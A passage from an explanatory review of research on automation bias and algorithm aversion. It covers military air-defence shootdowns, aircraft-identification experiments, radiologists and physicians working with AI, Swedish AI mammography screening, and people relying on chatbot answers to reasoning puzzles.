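The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. According to SpaceNews, the board concluded that the system had too much autonomy, its combat identification worked poorly, and operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets. The board also called the underlying problem "not exactly a surprise", according to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*.

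Hawley had warned the Army about it in 1992. He traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit and not firing would be catastrophic. Patriot worked in crowded skies, where its rules could not handle ambiguous cases reliably. But it had seemed to do well against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army came to trust it too much. The Army then reduced the training and experience of Patriot crews.

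In Hawley's view, an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if a person sits at the controls. An Army general described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic, which is close to the problem Bainbridge had identified in industrial plants twenty years earlier.

The Army later taught crews to question Patriot's classifications and added more oversight of decisions to fire. But Hawley reports that the Army did not lengthen training substantially, and that crews still made similar mistakes in tests when events departed from the script. Immediately after the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence, although ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask. No more missiles came during the invasion, so the rule was never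 tested against one.

### How the Army and Navy used similar machines

Aegis and Patriot can both identify tracks automatically, pick out threats for a person to engage, or fire without human input unless someone intervenes. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita argue that despite these similar capabilities, the Navy and the Army had their crews work with the machines in very different ways.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and training emphasised rote drills. The Navy had several qualified sailors help identify each aircraft, even when Aegis was in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy manual warned sailors that IFF equipment might malfunction and stressed their own responsibility. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe the Army as biased towards the system and the Navy as biased towards the human.

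The crews' different situations help explain their different errors. A Patriot crew had to decide quickly whether to overrule a classification they had been trained to trust. On the *Vincennes*, information passed through several people before it reached the captain, and any of them could introduce a mistake or repeat one. The extra people provided little protection when the adviser relayed a colleague's report without checking it.

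But the evidence that these policies caused the accidents is limited. The Navy manual appeared three years after the *Vincennes* shootdown and may reflect lessons from it. Under the manual, crews who were short of time and had received no correct IFF reply were to assume that the aircraft was an enemy. That rule reflects distrust of the equipment, but it would also have favored treating the Tornado as an enemy. The two services also faced different threats, and Patriot needed a high level of automation because ballistic missiles leave people so little time to respond.

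### What single disasters can show

A well-documented accident can establish that a kind of failure happens outside laboratory experiments with students. In the Tornado case, trained soldiers acted on a computer's wrong classification and fired when their own lives and other people's were at stake. In the *Vincennes* case, the crew acted on a false report while the correct figure was on a console in front of them.

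Accidents cannot show how often crews follow bad advice, because investigators choose cases by their outcome. Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among 11 Patriot engagements in the 2003 war, or 18%. The rate at which crews followed bad advice depends instead on how many false alarms they encountered, including those where they held fire. The same two shootdowns would mean a rate of 100% if the crews had encountered only two false alarms, and 5% if they had encountered forty.

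The cases don't show whether over-reliance or under-reliance does more harm. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado and concluded that a working encrypted IFF alone would have prevented the shootdown. The Patriot crew's trust in the system and the broken transponder both contributed, but one accident can't show how much each mattered. To find out how often people follow wrong advice or reject correct advice, researchers need to also record decisions that don't lead to accidents, or create both kinds of error in an experiment.

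## Aircraft identification by cadets and civilians: good advice refused and bad advice accepted

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people respond to right and wrong advice. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's, judging by the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with either ten or seven seconds to identify each aircraft. The first five of these were easier than the last five, in which one of the three features could be completely hidden.

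After each answer, the participant usually received advice from a supposed team member, either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The experimenters described this adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still being tested. The participant could then keep or change the answer. In about one round in nine, the participant received no advice and the first answer stood.

### Knowledge of AI and willingness to follow it

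Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to fall in between. This would be a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The researchers scored each participant's AI background based on familiarity with AI, experience of using it and programming, and a two-question quiz.

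The results followed the predicted curve. When the AI gave the advice, people with the lowest scores had a 20% chance of changing their answer. The chance rose to 25% for people with middle scores and fell to 16% for those with the highest.

But the curve includes every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so it shows how much people relied on the AI, not how often they relied on it too much. The falling end is also based on few people, since about three quarters of the participants scored below a third of the maximum and only 25 answered both quiz questions correctly. And because all the advice came from the AI, the curve can't show whether people who know a lot about AI are wary of machines or slow to take anyone's advice.

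Another result is better evidence about judgement. Horowitz and Kahn looked at cases where people who did badly during practice changed their answer to follow the AI, and either corrected a mistake or introduced one. About half of these changes were corrections at the lowest levels of AI background, compared with nearly 70% at the highest.

### Cadets at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. Their main figures come from the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

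| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all counted trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| "Rejected" right advice, as a share of all counted trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a predicted share of wrong-advice trials | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Right answers in practice | 52% | 77% |

The 9.0% and 3.9% are lower than the rates at which people followed wrong advice when they got it, because about half of the counted trials had right advice. The predictions of 18.2% and 8.3% come from a regression that used only the wrong-advice trials and adjusted for age, sex, practice score, background in AI and attitudes towards it. The cadets still made less than half as many of these errors.

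The figures for rejecting right advice are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues count people as following advice only if they switch their answer to match it. They say they limited the analysis to advice that contradicted the first answer, but the number of trials suggests otherwise. The 702 civilians each did five easier trials, and the AI gave advice in four ninths of these, or about 1,560. That is close to the 1,592 trials in the table, so the count seems to include nearly every trial with AI advice, including those where the participant had already given the AI's answer.

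If so, a civilian who correctly identified an aircraft, got the same answer from the AI and kept it was counted as rejecting correct advice. Someone who ignored the AI completely would have shown "algorithm aversion" in about 50% of trials and automation bias in none, so the reported 45% is close to the maximum. Kahn and colleagues conclude that people were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept incorrect advice, but these counts can't support that comparison.

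The true rate of refusal depends on how often the first answers were right, which Kahn and colleagues report only for the practice rounds. If half of the cadets' 516 trials had correct advice, the cadets switched to the right answer in about 29 of those 258 trials. At their practice accuracy of 77%, they would have disagreed with correct advice about 59 times and refused it in about half of those cases. At 60% accuracy, they would have disagreed about 103 times and refused it in roughly 70% of those cases. For the civilians, whose practice accuracy was 52%, the same calculation gives a refusal rate of 80%. So the cadets may have been much better than the civilians at accepting good advice, or about the same.

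It is also unclear how much advice people should have accepted. The experimenters made the advice right or wrong at random, so on a question with two answers it was no more useful than guessing. But participants didn't know this, and a civilian who had barely beaten chance during practice and had just heard that the AI had been extensively tested had good reason to follow it.

The experiment does allow a direct comparison between AI and human advice. Cadets changed their answer 6.5% of the time after advice from the AI and 6.1% after advice from the human analyst. For civilians, the figures were 12.1% and 11.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant, so there is little sign that either group refused advice *because* it came from an algorithm. (The absolute rates are uncertain, since the summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high, at 14% for cadets and 23% for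 civilians.)

### Did training make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education, including the academy's teaching on AI, may help explain why the cadets followed wrong advice less often, though they say they cannot prove it. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) makes a stronger claim in its headline, although nobody received training as part of the experiment.

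The cadets differed from the civilians in other ways. They were all American, while the civilians came from nine countries. Of the cadets, 72% were men, compared with 43% of the civilians. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey. The civilians took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets. In between, chatbots became part of many students' daily lives, and people learned from experience that AI can be confidently wrong.

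Lack of effort is another possible explanation. The civilians got 52% right in untimed practice, barely better than guessing, which suggests that many of them found the task very hard or didn't try. Someone who clicks at random will sometimes switch to a wrong answer that the AI recommends, without trusting the AI.

The regression also gives little evidence that knowing about AI protected the cadets. They scored much higher than the civilians on AI background, but people with higher scores were not significantly less likely to follow wrong advice.

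One result fits the training explanation better. The cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was still being tested. The civilians' rates were nearly the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%. West Point tries to teach cadets to trust a system in proportion to the evidence that it works, and they seem to have done so here. Or they may simply have read the descriptions more carefully.

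To find out whether training works, researchers would have to train randomly chosen cadets and compare them with the rest. Skitka's flight-simulator experiment did this with students, and explaining automation bias to them reduced commission errors but not omission errors. The aircraft test could not measure omission errors because participants could revise their answer only after receiving advice.

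### Giving up on an algorithm after seeing it err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides stronger evidence that people refuse good advice. In the first of its five studies, participants and a statistical model used the same application data to predict how well real MBA students had done. Each participant first saw the model's results over 15 predictions, their own results, both or neither. They then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus for the next ten.

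Betting on the model would have earned people an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for betting on themselves. But people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on themselves.

Two of the other studies used an easier task, ranking US states by number of airline passengers. People's average error on this task was nearly twice the model's. Again, people who saw the model perform were less likely to choose it. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both sets of results, and the model had done better for 610 of them (83%). Even these 610 were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, although the difference was not statistically significant in one of the four studies that allowed the comparison.

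The same thing happened when people chose between the model and another participant, so pride in their own predictions can't be the whole explanation. Dietvorst and colleagues argue that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. A driver who takes a bad detour thinks little of it, but may stop using a GPS that recommends one.

This is better evidence of under-reliance than the aircraft counts, because the researchers knew the model was more accurate and the participants lost money by rejecting it. Under-reliance could also be widespread. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a review of 136 studies on predicting human health and behaviour, in which algorithms beat human forecasters by 10% on average.

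However, people had to let the algorithm make all ten predictions or none, whereas most users of decision aids can accept some advice and reject the rest. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020) found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Some of the apparent aversion to algorithms may therefore be reluctance to give up control.

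### People discount advice from anyone

People also tend to give other people's advice too little weight. Researchers measure this with *weight on advice*, which is how far someone moves from their first answer towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

For example, someone who guesses that a man weighs 140 pounds, hears a guess of 160 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of 50%. If the adviser is another person picked at random, 50% is usually the best weight, because averaging two independent guesses tends to cancel some of their errors. But people typically move only 30–35% of the way towards the advice, according to research summarised in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019).

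Psychologists attribute this partly to people's overconfidence in their own judgement. It offers a simple explanation for why participants in the aircraft test rarely changed their answers, whether the advice came from an AI or a person. They had already committed to an answer when the advice arrived.

Logg and colleagues tested whether people discount advice from algorithms more than advice from other people by giving everyone the same advice and changing only the label. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then received an estimate of 163 pounds, one pound below the truth. On average, they moved their guesses 45% of the way toward the estimate if they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% if they thought it came from other people. Logg and colleagues found the same preference, which they call *algorithm appreciation*, when people predicted how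 songs would do in the charts and whether strangers would find each other attractive.

Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers in the field to predict the results of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers wrongly expected people to give less weight to the algorithm.

When people had to choose one estimate to bet on, 88% chose an algorithm's over another participant's, and 66% chose it over their own. This experiment reused the airline-passenger task from Dietvorst and colleagues, but nobody saw the algorithm's results before choosing. In the original studies, people who hadn't seen the model perform also either preferred it or were roughly indifferent. Other researchers have nevertheless cited those studies as proof that people distrust algorithms in general.

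People can prefer algorithms to human advisers and still rely too little on the algorithms. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told some participants that their advice came from one randomly chosen person, and others that it came from an algorithm that drew on 314 people's estimates. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of about 25%, when 50% would have been best. They gave the algorithm's advice 34%, although an average of 314 guesses is so much more accurate than one that they should have adopted it almost entirely.

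### When people over-rely and when they refuse

Two large reviews from 2025 confirm that people sometimes prefer AI and sometimes prefer humans. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) pooled 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when it seemed more capable than a person and the task did not call for a personal approach. Otherwise, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations. According to MIT Sloan's account of the review, people favour AI for tasks such as forecasting sales. Coders rated each task for these two qualities, so the pattern may partly reflect other differences between the studies.

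Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) found a smaller average preference against AI among consumers, of 0.21 standard deviations. They argue that this resistance depends heavily on context, is changing quickly, and often results from how researchers study it. For example, results may depend on whether a study requires people to act on the advice. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis that separates people who only evaluate advice from people who must decide whether to follow it, and reports a strong preference for human advice among those who must decide.

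A preference alone doesn't determine whether people over-rely or under-rely on an aid, though. Their situation matters too.

People seem to resist advice more when they already have an answer. The students in the flight simulator did not have to record their own judgement before the aid gave its directive, and they obeyed 65% of its wrong directives. In the aircraft test, where everyone answered first, the civilians followed wrong advice about 18% of the time. The tasks were too different for this gap to measure the effect of answering first. For example, the simulator's aid was usually right, and the students were busy with a joystick. But people who ask a chatbot before thinking about a question are closer to the students' position than to the civilians'.

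Professionals may be more attached to their own views. Logg and colleagues asked 70 US national security professionals to make forecasts, such as whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by a certain date. The professionals gave little weight to advice from people or algorithms, and with the algorithm's advice their forecasts were less accurate than those of 301 members of the public. Some doctors also give AI too little weight. Yet nearly all the professional pilots in the simulator shut down a healthy engine because of one false message, so expertise does not reliably stop people from following a machine.

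Seeing an aid perform can raise or lower people's trust in it. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lost confidence in a good model after seeing its imperfections. Knowledge at Wharton's *Would You Trust AI for Ethical Advice?* (2026) reports that people viewed AI's ethical advice more favourably after seeing how good it could be. Perhaps people expect a statistical model to be nearly perfect but expect very little of a machine's moral guidance. Most experiments involve one-off decisions, as *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* points out, so they reveal little about what people do after months with the same aid.

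People may also lose confidence in an aid and still not check it. The simulator students underestimated their aid's reliability but kept obeying it. Deciding beforehand whether to bet on a model is different from deciding whether to question a message that appears during a busy task.

People seem to rely more on advice when a question is hard to answer alone. In the nine-country survey, they changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, when part of the aircraft was hidden. Science 2.0's *What Skynet?* (2021) describes a study in which people relied more on algorithms as a task became harder.

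Experts too can readily adopt an AI's view when there is no clear answer to check it against. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI agent and recommend a policy. Several decisions had two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would argue for. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. This was not over-reliance, since both options were defensible.

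High stakes may instead make people reluctant to follow AI advice. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real AI targeting aid. They showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). This is evidence against the idea that soldiers generally defer to AI. But refusing a recommendation to strike is not necessarily a mistake, even if the AI is usually right. If a wrong strike would kill many civilians and a missed target can be found again, it makes sense to demand more certainty than the AI can offer.

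## Radiologists and physicians working with AI

Medicine offers more detailed evidence about professionals than accidents do, because researchers can give many doctors the same cases and compare their answers with a reference diagnosis. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. Each X-ray came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product but actually simulated by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

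*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of scans that each group rated correctly:

| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the least experienced, but still got over half of the scans wrong.

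The drop from 79.7% to 19.8% overstates the harm done by wrong suggestions because it also includes the gain from right ones. Nobody rated the scans without a suggestion, so the two effects can't be separated. If the inexperienced radiologists would have scored 60% alone, for example, right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40. BI-RADS also has several categories, so a radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion and still choose another wrong rating.

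A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include unaided readings. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. There were only about three readers at each level, so one unusually confident expert could account for much of the difference between levels.

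Radiology residents show a similar pattern. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, misleading AI output nearly halved early-stage residents' accuracy on malignant cases, while the accuracy of residents who had finished a breast-imaging rotation stayed about the same. But even with correct AI output, the early-stage residents chose the right BI-RADS category for only 44% of malignant cases. Residents who can't yet rate a scan themselves have little to check the AI against, so their errors may come as much from lack of skill as from misplaced trust.

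Wrong advice can also affect how radiologists examine images. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which the median radiologist's *sensitivity*, the share of cancers caught, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. The radiologists also fixated less and looked for less time. The missed cancers were omission errors, and they fit the theory that people give less attention to a task when an aid seems to be handling it.

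### Too little weight, and the same evidence twice

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists usually gave an AI's estimates too little weight. They recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients and estimate the probability of various conditions. The radiologists saw some X-rays alone, and others with the patient's clinical history, the AI's probability estimates, or both. The AI used only the X-ray. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the answers with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

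The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists. Seeing its estimates moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% of the way toward the AI's, but did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. Clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

Gains in some cases and losses in others cancelled out in the average. The AI helped when it gave a condition a very low probability, and did harm when its estimate was uncertain. Extra information should not make a rational person's judgements worse on average, because they can ignore it if it is useless. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked for mistakes in how the radiologists combined the AI's estimates with their own.

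Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists made two errors when combining the AI's evidence with their own. First, they gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own a weight of 0.88, when the right weight for each, after allowing for any overlap, is 1. The researchers call this *automation neglect*, the opposite of automation bias. Second, the radiologists treated the AI's reading as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

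Suppose one patient in ten has pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow that is three times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. The radiologist multiplies the odds by three, which gives 3 to 9, or a probability of 25%. The AI then flags the scan, and its flags are also three times as common in patients with pneumonia.

If the two readings are independent, the radiologist can multiply again:

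odds after both readings = starting odds × radiologist's factor × AI's factor

The radiologist's and the AI's readings are independent here if, among patients with pneumonia, knowing the radiologist's reading doesn't help predict the AI's, and the same is true among patients without pneumonia. If the AI flagged the scan only because of a shadow the radiologist has already counted, its flag adds no new information about whether the patient has pneumonia.

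| | Odds of pneumonia | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone reads the scan | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| After the radiologist's reading | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| After both, if the readings are independent | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| After both, if the AI used only the same shadow | 3 to 9 | 25% |

A radiologist who arrives at 50% in the last case has counted the same shadow twice. Most real cases probably fall between these extremes, because the AI and the radiologist notice some of the same features and some different ones.

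The two mistakes can occur together. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, the weights are exponents, so an AI factor of 3 with a weight of 0.26 multiplies the odds by only about 1.33. With both estimated weights, the radiologist in the example would arrive at about 34%. That estimate is too low if the readings are independent and too high if they come from the same shadow.

Radiologists who ignore the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own can adjust their estimates in the wrong direction, which could explain why the AI's advice did harm. Suppose the AI gives a probability of 30%, above the usual 10%. On its own, that score is a reason for more suspicion. But if the radiologist has already noticed a shadow that normally leads the AI to give 60%, the score should make them less suspicious. Giving the AI too little weight would not by itself explain the harm, because a radiologist who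 does only that still benefits from adjusting in the right direction, though not far enough.

The researchers estimate that radiologists who saw the AI's output moved their assessments the wrong way in 22.5% of readings, which increased the average error in those readings by 4.2 percentage points. In another 25.1%, they moved the right way without overshooting, and their average error fell by 9.5 points. In the rest, they moved the right way but could overshoot, and their average error rose by 3.2 points. These changes almost exactly cancel out across all readings.

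The evidence for underweighting is stronger than the evidence for double counting. In a different model that assumed radiologists fully allow for the overlap, the AI's weight rose to 0.53 but was still far too low. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on AI recommendations, also found that people gave AI too little weight. The case for double counting depends more on the choice of model, which the researchers had not specified in advance. But the double-counting model was the only one they tried that reproduced the harm from uncertain AI estimates, and other explanations, such as a reluctance to rule out disease, fitted less well.

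The effect of overlap also depends on how good the AI is. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) derives mathematically which combinations of ability and overlap make a person with AI perform better than either alone, which make the person perform worse, and which make it best to use the AI by itself.

These results can be consistent with the mammography experiment, in which radiologists clearly did worse when they followed a fake AI's wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues' table shows how much wrong advice hurt performance, while a weight describes how people respond to all advice, and someone can give good advice too little weight and still be misled by bad advice. The advice also took different forms. The mammography radiologists saw a single rating from a system that had just been right ten times in a row. The chest radiologists saw a probability, after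 studying fifty examples of the AI's output and learning that it had no access to the clinical history.

### Physicians and a flawed chatbot

A chatbot can give a doctor a full argument for a diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible that a chatbot's fluent, confident language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial conducted in Pakistan between June and August 2025. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received suggestions into which the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors. About 70%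 of physicians consulted the chatbot, and those in the group with flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

The researchers assigned the groups at random, so the errors very probably caused the difference. Physicians who never opened the chatbot could not have been misled by it, so the effect on those who did was probably about 1.4 times the average. Every group had access to ChatGPT, so the trial measures how much worse bad advice is than good advice, not how much worse it is than none. Twenty hours of AI training did not make the physicians immune to bad advice, though untrained physicians might have done worse.

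The same team then tested a remedy. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues randomized 72 AI-trained physicians, again with six cases. The trial's listing on Decentrialz describes a nudge that combines information about the chatbot's overall accuracy with a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. According to the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch had recommended something similar for mammography, along with making users feel accountable for their decisions.

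Only the confidence signal can help a physician pick out the wrong answers, but it is also a new piece of advice. If it shows high confidence in a wrong diagnosis, it gives the physician one more reason to accept it. (Explanations carry a similar risk, which a later section examines.)

### Breast screening in Sweden

In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) measured whether doctors do better or worse with a real AI system that is usually right, which experiments with planted errors do not show. They randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's screening programme either to screening with AI or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every scan without AI.

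In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each scan that scored 10, and one read each of the others. The radiologists could see the score and, on the riskier scans, marks on suspicious areas.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
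| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rates come from earlier results of the same trial, which *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reviews. AI also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

The higher sensitivity comes almost entirely from the extra cancers found at screening (first row). Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer appeared between screenings, which could easily be due to chance. Without AI, radiologists might have found some of the extra cancers at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm. The trial shows that screening with AI finds more cancers without more false alarms, but it doesn't yet show how many women are better off.

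This workflow differs from the planted-error experiments. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the later suggestions wrong, whereas the Swedish radiologists saw errors only as often as a working product made them. As well as advising, the Swedish software determined how many radiologists read each scan, which directed their effort to the scans most likely to show cancer. Two radiologists still read the scans of the women with the highest scores, so either could catch the other's mistake.

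The Swedish trial also compared two whole systems and measured only the overall result, so it can't show whether individual radiologists relied on the AI too much. About a fifth of the cancers in the AI group went undetected at screening, and some radiologists may have overlooked a cancer because its risk score was low. A good overall result doesn't rule this out, since the flight-simulator students made errors of this kind and still did better overall than students without an aid.

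The results also may not carry over to other ways of using AI. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* lists three ways: AI can replace one of two radiologists, sort scans by risk, or advise a radiologist who is still deciding. The Swedish system combined sorting with advice. Sorting can influence radiologists even without advice, because they may judge scans differently if they know that cancer is common in the group they are reading.

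### When the aid is better than the doctor

Over-reliance is easy to recognize when a doctor who would have been right follows an AI that is wrong, but harder to define when the AI is right far more often than the doctor.

In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors, asking questions, ordering tests and debating the diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

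If one of these physicians used the system on 100 of the hard cases and accepted every answer, they would be wrong 17 times, and all 17 errors would count as over-reliance. They would be wrong 64 times if they always chose their own answer instead.

A physician might try to pick out the AI's mistakes. If the two make mistakes independently, the physician will know the answer to about 6 of the 17 cases that the AI gets wrong, but will be mistaken about 53 of the 83 that it gets right. When only one of them is right, it is the AI about nine times out of ten. Even a physician who overruled the AI in only those 6 cases would raise the number of correct answers from 83 to just 89. The true figure could be higher or lower, depending on whether physicians and the AI struggle with the same cases.

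A physician who accepts a wrong answer from a usually accurate AI system does not necessarily over-trust it. Clearer signs of over-trust would be following the system despite knowing something important that it was never given, ignoring the uncertainty it reports, or using it for a type of patient it hasn't been tested on.

One argument for deferring to an AI is that people are bad at combining its judgement with their own. Most of the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment would have been more accurate if they had copied the AI. The researchers also calculated the best way to use the AI's estimate to assign each case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who could see the estimate. The third option was rarely best. When the AI was confident that a condition was absent, radiologists who saw its estimate moved only part of the way towards it, and so did worse than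 the AI alone. Seeing the estimate also did not save them time.

How much to leave to the AI depended on the cost of a missed diagnosis. If the cost was below $100, the AI should decide nearly every case. If the cost was high enough, a radiologist should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's estimate. Yet the AI tools that US regulators have approved usually support a doctor's decision, an arrangement that was seldom the best one in the calculation.

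Some evidence from breast screening also supports deferring to AI. In ScreenTrustCAD, another trial covered by *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists, which met the trial's standard for being no worse.

Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists did better than the AI on cases where the AI was unsure, which is the first reason to keep an independent check. They also found that radiologists benefited from clinical history, which the AI did not have. The AI and the doctor should therefore be compared on a particular kind of case, with the information each has, rather than by their overall scores.

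Microsoft's results also leave open how the system would compare with the care patients actually receive. Park (2026) points out in the Korean outlet iNews24 that hospitals normally give such difficult cases to specialists or teams, whom the study did not test. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish outcomes for patients. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients. These limits are a reason not to dismiss specialists or assume that the AI would keep the same lead on a ward, but they do not give a generalist working alone a good reason to prefer their own first guess to the AI's on the cases the study tested.

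A check is also useful because one AI system can repeat the same mistake across thousands of patients. If every doctor defers, nobody may notice. Doctors who are less accurate than the AI could still reveal such a pattern by reading a random sample of cases on their own, without needing to overrule the AI in each one. But they would need to stay in practice, and there is evidence of skill loss among endoscopists who work with AI.

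For any of this to work, doctors have to record their own judgement before they see the AI's. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes one way to do this, which ScreenTrustCAD tested. Two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score passed a set threshold, the scan went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Two radiologists with the AI did better than two radiologists alone.

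Keeping the radiologists blind to the AI's result stops them from copying it, but doesn't make the readings statistically independent, because all three readers look at the same image. When the AI and a radiologist agree, the group still has to ask whether the two noticed different signs of cancer or the same shadow. This kind of check also takes more work than reading without AI, whereas the Swedish workflow cut radiologists' reading by almost half.

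## Chatbot answers to reasoning and knowledge questions

Most people who ask a chatbot a question have much less training to check its answer against than doctors do, and they can copy the answer without forming their own view. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call this *cognitive surrender*. They ran three experiments with 1,372 participants to find out how readily it happens.

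The participants worked on seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could choose whether to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short, confident explanation. The third experiment added pay and feedback for some participants. The table shows the share of puzzles people got right.

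| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

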